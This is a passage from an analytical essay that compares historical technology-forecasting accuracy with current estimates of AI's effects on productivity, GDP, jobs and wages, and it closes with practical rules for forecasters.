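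For Mullins's study, Open Philanthropy chose reports from governments, industry bodies and research institutes, and Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The team could determine the outcomes of 435, and about a third of those forecasts had succeeded.

| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
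| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Forecasts of the economy did worst, and the gap is too large to be luck. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A forecast that lasers will cut metal comes true as soon as somebody uses one to do so, while a forecast that world output will grow 3.5 per cent a year has to match a number. More than half of the economic forecasts also came from scenarios, which their writers did not always mean as predictions. Only about a tenth came from extending measured trends, which had the highest success rate, 48 per cent, of any method with more than a few forecasts.

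Mullins tested whether any forecasting method did clearly worse than an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21 per cent of the time, and none did. Mullins also concluded that every method beat guessing, but the test could not show that. Forecasts made by asking experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time, though nearly all of them came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation. Some of that report's predictions were so loosely worded that they seemed to have come true before 1964. For example, it predicted a light rocket weapon for soldiers, but the bazooka had existed since 1942.

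Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time, about as often as ten-year forecasts, at 34 per cent. But the scoring rule allowed a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three, so the distant forecasts were not as precise.

Mullins also found, as Fye and colleagues had, that forecasters were as likely to date an event too late as too early. Mullins could measure this only for the 236 forecasts, out of 423 in the statistical analysis, whose events had happened. Any of the other 187 events that happen later will have been forecast too early, so this measure probably understates over-optimism.

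The economic forecasts that Mullins scored came from reports published between 1964 and 2000, and many were about total output, so they are a weak guide to how well people foresaw the effects of steam or electricity on pay. The survey of 1893 contains some more useful forecasts, though its contributors were not a random sample. William Peffer, a senator from Kansas, expected a five-hour working day by the 1990s, and John Ingalls, a former senator from the same state, expected the gulf between rich and poor to widen. Charles Foster, the Treasury secretary, thought electricity would become so much cheaper that people would use it everywhere, for lifts, household appliances and all sorts of machinery. Foster was right about the direction and gave a reason, but he named no price, so the size of the fall he expected can't be scored.

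## Present forecasts of AI's economic effects set against this record

Charles Foster expected electricity to become much cheaper, but he named no price. People who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) usually do give numbers, so later readers can check them. Economists using almost the same formula have published estimates from 0.07 to 2.10 percentage points a year for how much AI could add to total factor productivity growth. Some people in the AI industry expect the whole economy to grow by 10 per cent a year or more.

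### One formula, five answers

Daron Acemoglu, who studied Ricardo and the weavers with Simon Johnson, published the formula in 2024. He reasoned that when AI makes a task cheaper, the economy gains roughly what it saves on that task. The total gain is then the product of four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where using it pays × labour cost saved × labour's share of the cost

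Acemoglu multiplied 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% to get 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own estimates into the formula the same year and got ten times as much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used similar inputs for three scenarios of the American economy up to 2030. All five versions in the table come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

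| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy in tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
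| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a logarithm, so 0.80 means that a task costs 55 per cent less than before.

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's. None of these gaps looks absurd alone, but multiplied together they make a gap of about tenfold. The first and third inputs depend mostly on what AI can do. The second depends on costs and habits inside firms, which the engineers who expected a motor on every machine misjudged. The formula also doesn't specify how long the gain will take. Acemoglu assumed ten years, and if it took twenty, his yearly figure would halve.

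Korinek and colleagues work with the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. In the modest one of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) puts American GDP in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI, and at $34.10 trillion, $36.34 trillion or $44.44 trillion in the three scenarios. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 per cent higher than without AI. This is much more than the 13.4 per cent gain in total factor productivity, because firms in the model also install more capital.

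The team also surveyed American adults, whose median answers matched the substantial scenario, with GDP 8 per cent higher by 2030 and 4 per cent fewer people in cognitive jobs. In Anthropic's web page *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, unemployment stays within its historical range as long as AI no more than doubles normal growth. The scenarios are conditional, like Weintraub's 1937 calculation, and readers can just as easily mistake the extreme one for a prediction.

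### From 2.5 per cent a year to an economy that doubles

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 (2026) that he expects American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year. The interview appeared in the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that present models, used as people now use them, could add 1.8 points a year, a larger increase than Furman expects, according to 赵 in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. The Congressional Budget Office expects long-run growth of 1.7 per cent, and the most optimistic forecast at the Federal Reserve is about 2.4 per cent.

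McCrory's evidence is the time that users of Anthropic's products spent on real tasks. It has the same weakness as the manufacturers' reports that Crocker summarised in 1901. People use AI for the tasks it does well, so savings on those tasks are weak evidence of what it would save on others.

Forecasts from inside the AI industry are much higher. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that mentions 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to expect the economy to double within a year in the 2030s. An October 2025 compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, which Moll and Imas cite, shows that double-digit forecasts are common among insiders.

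The economists Moll and Imas, who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, think growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They advise people to think first about how rich a given growth rate would make a country. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year makes a country twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 per cent makes it ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in 30 years.

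They accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, because machines that replace workers remove the labour shortage that normally slows an economy. But they argue that such growth requires all of five conditions: firms must automate quickly across the whole economy; buyers must keep spending heavily on whatever AI makes cheap; there must be customers for the extra output and investment to produce it; AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain; and AI must speed up research enormously. Nassau Senior made a version of the second point about cheap cotton in 1830.

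Someone who gave each of the five conditions an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all five at 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. But the conditions are not independent. An AI that could run a research laboratory could probably also automate offices quickly, so that person's estimate should be higher. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies is about how closely these conditions are linked.

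Moll has bet that American GDP per person will not grow 15 per cent in any year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a year, which implies a probability of 20 per cent. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so an economy that fell from 100 to 85 and recovered would not count as having grown nearly 18 per cent. The bet is far easier to score than most forecasts, but odds agreed by one pair of bettors are weak evidence of what most people expect. The same article reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects GDP growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

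### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, mainly forecasts the technology itself. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues predicted in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match human abilities generally, though their median dates were somewhat later.

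In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75. At 65 per cent, two years of predicted progress would take about three. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but they judged this a worse measure.

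Their dates have moved a good deal. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading laboratory would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence.

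In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR, which measures what AI models can do, guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 per cent even under their most aggressive model.

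The forecasters published their errors sooner than most do. But they were surprised by that much only three months after reporting more confidence, which suggests that their ranges were too narrow, as Kahn and Wiener's were in 1967. The new dates also depend heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast, but they are also urging companies to pause. If companies do, nobody will be able to score the forecast in the ordinary way. The forecast is also about what AI can do, so a reader who wants an economic forecast would also have to estimate how firms and customers will use it.

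Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus on that step. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Unlike some who make this point, they also ask whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance with computer simulation. In the four theses that define their view, they name a mechanism, as Duncan did in his warning about machine tools, but give no numbers or dates.

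### Adoption, productivity and jobs in 2026

The economic data do not yet strongly favour any of these forecasts. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues did most of the analysis for *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) in June. They found that firms and consumers were taking up AI rapidly, but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. Spending on data centres had risen sharply enough to push up memory chip prices and headline inflation.

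Furman told 冯 that American labour productivity had grown 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, and that AI might have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI added about 0.14 points a year, well above the 0.02 points a year that steam added between 1800 and 1830. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, came into use. In 冯's report, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD calculated that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025, and that it fell in 2026.

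Furman sorts firms into those that are losing productivity while staff work out how to use AI, a majority that have hardly begun to use it, and perhaps 10 per cent that have made it work and gained a lot. In October the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, looked at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Linford (2026), in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, reports that their profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat. The flat margins prove little, since competition can make firms pass savings on to customers, as it did with railway fares. The flat revenue per worker is better evidence that most large companies had not yet gained much.

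Jobs have changed little so far. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent when McCrory spoke in September, and he said people still mostly used AI to extend their own work. Carollo and colleagues found some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. Mihov dismisses companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs, saying they hired too many people during and after the pandemic. He may be right, but Kaplan's imaginary coal mine of 1937 showed how hard it is to assign any lost job to one cause.

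Flat figures after four years fit a technology that will transform the economy and one that will not. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds that AI will have very large effects, and thinks the national figures would look flat at this stage in 90 per cent of such cases and in every other case. The odds after seeing flat figures are:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47 per cent

Flat productivity should hardly change a forecaster's mind about AI. David's remark about dynamos is a good reply to someone who treats it as proof that AI has failed, but the remark is no evidence that AI will succeed, because the statistics looked just as flat a few years after the laser was invented.

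### Calibrating a forecast of 1.5 points a year

In a forecast from the middle of the range, AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker from 2026 to 2036. A worker would then produce about 16 per cent more by 2036 than without AI (1.015¹⁰ ≈ 1.16). Steam at its peak added 0.41 points a year for twenty years, or about 8.5 per cent in total (1.0041²⁰ ≈ 1.085). The forecast gain is therefore nearly twice steam's best, in half the time. Computers and telecommunications contributed 1.50 points a year between 1995 and 2004, so the forecast rate does have a precedent.

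To calibrate the forecast against steam, factory machinery and electricity, we can replace its rate with each technology's peak rate and assume the gains start late. The table shows the resulting gain in output per worker by 2036.

| Yearly gain once it starts | Starts in 2026 | Starts in 2030 | Starts in 2034 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50 points, as with computers, 1995–2004 | 16.1% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
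| 0.41 points, as with steam, 1850–70 | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.37 points, as with electricity, 1919–29 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

A four-year delay removes about two-fifths of the gain, and an eight-year delay removes four-fifths. Past technologies give no clear guide to how long a delay to assume. Steam took about 80 years to reach its peak effect and electricity about 40. Computers took 15 years from the microchip of 1959 to produce the smaller gains that began in 1974, and 36 years to produce the surge of 1995. If the same delays ran from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains would start in 2037, 2058, 2062 or later, and none would arrive within the ten-year forecast period.

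But ChatGPT is only one possible starting point. In 2012 a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Counted from then, the shortest delay ends in 2027, and output per worker is about 14 per cent higher by 2036. Counted from the mid-1950s, when researchers named the field, every delay except steam's has already passed.

The nine numbers in the table average 4.7 per cent, but that figure depends on which rows we include, and the data give us no basis for choosing. The average is 2.4 per cent without the computer row and 9.5 per cent with only that row.

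We could predict little about AI's delay from three cases, even if we were sure that AI belonged with them. If all four delays came from the same distribution, AI's would have a one-in-four chance of being the shortest and a one-in-four chance of being the longest, so it would fall outside the range of past delays half the time. Each past delay is shorter than the last, but this is weak evidence of a trend, because three numbers in random order fall steadily one time in six. Economists also picked these three technologies because their effects were large. A fair sample would include promising technologies that never did much for growth.

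### Whether AI belongs with steam and electricity

The best reason to compare AI with electricity is that firms again have to reorganise before they benefit. McCrory told the Harvard audience that large companies keep their data behind internal barriers, and that a model can do little for them until they invest in rearranging that data. He and Furman both describe a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises. Steam showed no such dip, so a dip with AI is less certain than the need to reorganise.

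Old investments also slow firms down. A company with working software, trained staff and settled procedures is in the same position as the mill owner whose shafts were still worth using, so new firms may well move first. The gains are again uneven. McCrory finds that the main users are highly paid, highly skilled people, and he expects AI to widen inequality.

Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, accepts the comparison but expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam did, because computers had already done so. Users of AI also have less to build, which supports his forecast. A North Carolina factory needed a dam within about 30 kilometres, while an office with an internet connection can use a new model on the day it comes out. The slow construction now falls to suppliers, who must find chips, buildings and power for data centres.

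Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If customers received the full gain, the price of a given task would fall by two-thirds a year, much faster than the price of computers fell before 1995 or that of steam power in the nineteenth century. Furman adds that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so the gains would continue even if the models stopped improving.

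The strongest objection to the comparison is that AI may do the inventing and reorganising itself, whereas no steam engine could design a better engine or lay out a mill. Carollo and colleagues cite an AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as well as AI research on proteins and coding tools that speed up AI research. McCrory expects AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to make finding suppliers and negotiating contracts much cheaper, which would change what firms do for themselves.

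However, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers anyone can check, such as proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical, and that machines would still have to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort crying toddlers.

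*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that both sides of the debate over AI rely on beliefs about history that no experiment on AI can settle. It cites the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extended the doubling rate of coal extraction into a law of accelerating progress. Adams predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Jevons had used the same kind of coal figures to argue that growth must stop.

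Sceptics who prefer a curve that levels off have also made mistakes. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who had fitted many such curves, expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Fisher and Severini also distrust surveys of experts, since people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to respond. One such survey had a response rate of 31 per cent.

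They are right that the choice of curve is a judgement about history, and Wise's finding that expertise hardly improved forecasts supports their wish to consult people besides technical experts. But they understate how much new evidence can narrow the dispute. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, making all research 1.7 times as productive would offset only about ten years of decline (13 × log₂ 1.7 ≈ 9.95). METR's figure is for AI research at one company, so explosive growth would require the speed-up to spread to other fields or keep increasing, both of which researchers can measure.

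### Engels' pause as a warning

Some economists draw a lesson about pay rather than timing. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Stone Center's summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, treats the weavers and the flat wages of that period as a warning. It argues that workers share in the gains from a technology only when the technology creates new tasks and workers have the power to claim a share. Kishtainy makes a similar case. He lists telephone operators among the jobs that technology has created, though dial switches later eliminated most of those jobs.

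The historical evidence for the warning is mixed. Whether the average worker missed the gains depends on which wage series and prices a historian uses. Crafts and Mills attribute much of the wage stagnation to population growth, which is now slow in most rich countries. The Stone Center also attributes the collapse in weavers' pay to the power loom, although overcrowding in the trade explains more of the early fall. The weavers' case is therefore a better warning about trades that are easy to enter and temporarily well paid than about wages in general.

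Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, objects that a falling labour share need not mean lower pay. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent while GDP is 32.4 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. If GDP without AI is 100, workers get:

0.452 × 132.4 = 59.8

Workers would have received 60 without AI, so Tabarrok is right about total pay. But all the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from 40 to 72.6, or by 81 per cent. Using Brown's dollar figures, GDP in this scenario rises 43 per cent between 2026 and 2030 and total labour income 8 per cent. That is very close to Allen's original picture of 1780 to 1840, but over four years instead of sixty. Tabarrok's arithmetic therefore describes a pause like Allen's, though it also shows that a pause need not make workers poorer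 on average.

The average would hide large differences between workers, because nearly a fifth of cognitive workers have no job in that scenario. Someone who lost an office job at 50 would gain nothing from the steady total. Changes in rents and food prices would also affect whether people still in work could buy more.

### Rules for a forecaster

1. Forecast adoption, productivity, wages and the affected trades separately, each with its own date. In 1780 the spinners were right about their jobs and the manufacturers were right about the trade, and a single verdict on "the machines" would have hidden one of these facts.

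2. Say when the clock starts and what level you expect at the end. A promise of 1.5 extra points a year leaves out the delay, which can remove most of the gain. "Output per worker 10 per cent higher in 2036 than without AI" gives later readers something to check, provided the forecaster also writes down the path expected without AI.

3. Widen the range more for effects than for the technology. Forecasts of the economy did worst in Mullins's collection, and even for technology, fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely arrived in time. A forecaster who feels 80 per cent sure of a range for GDP should probably treat it as an even bet.

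4. Ask which job becomes the bottleneck once AI speeds up the one before it. This question would have warned a forecaster in 1800 that the power loom would not repeat the weaving boom. In medicine the next bottleneck may be clinical trials. If regulators speed those up, it may be the number of doctors or hospital beds.

5. For wages, name the prices and the people. Cheaper output and dearer rent can make the real product wage rise while living standards stall. Newcomers and people already in a trade also need separate forecasts, because dial telephones harmed working operators but not the young women who came after them.

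6. Decide in advance what would change your mind. Someone who expects a J-curve can explain away flat productivity for ever, so they should name the year by which the figures must rise. Someone who expects little from AI should name the growth rate that would prove them wrong. Moll has done this by betting on 15 per cent by 2033.

7. If the forecast is a warning, keep a record of what people did about it. Historians can judge the booklet of 1780 because they know that Parliament ignored its advice. If governments or companies slow AI down, a quiet 2028 will not show whether Lifland and colleagues were wrong.
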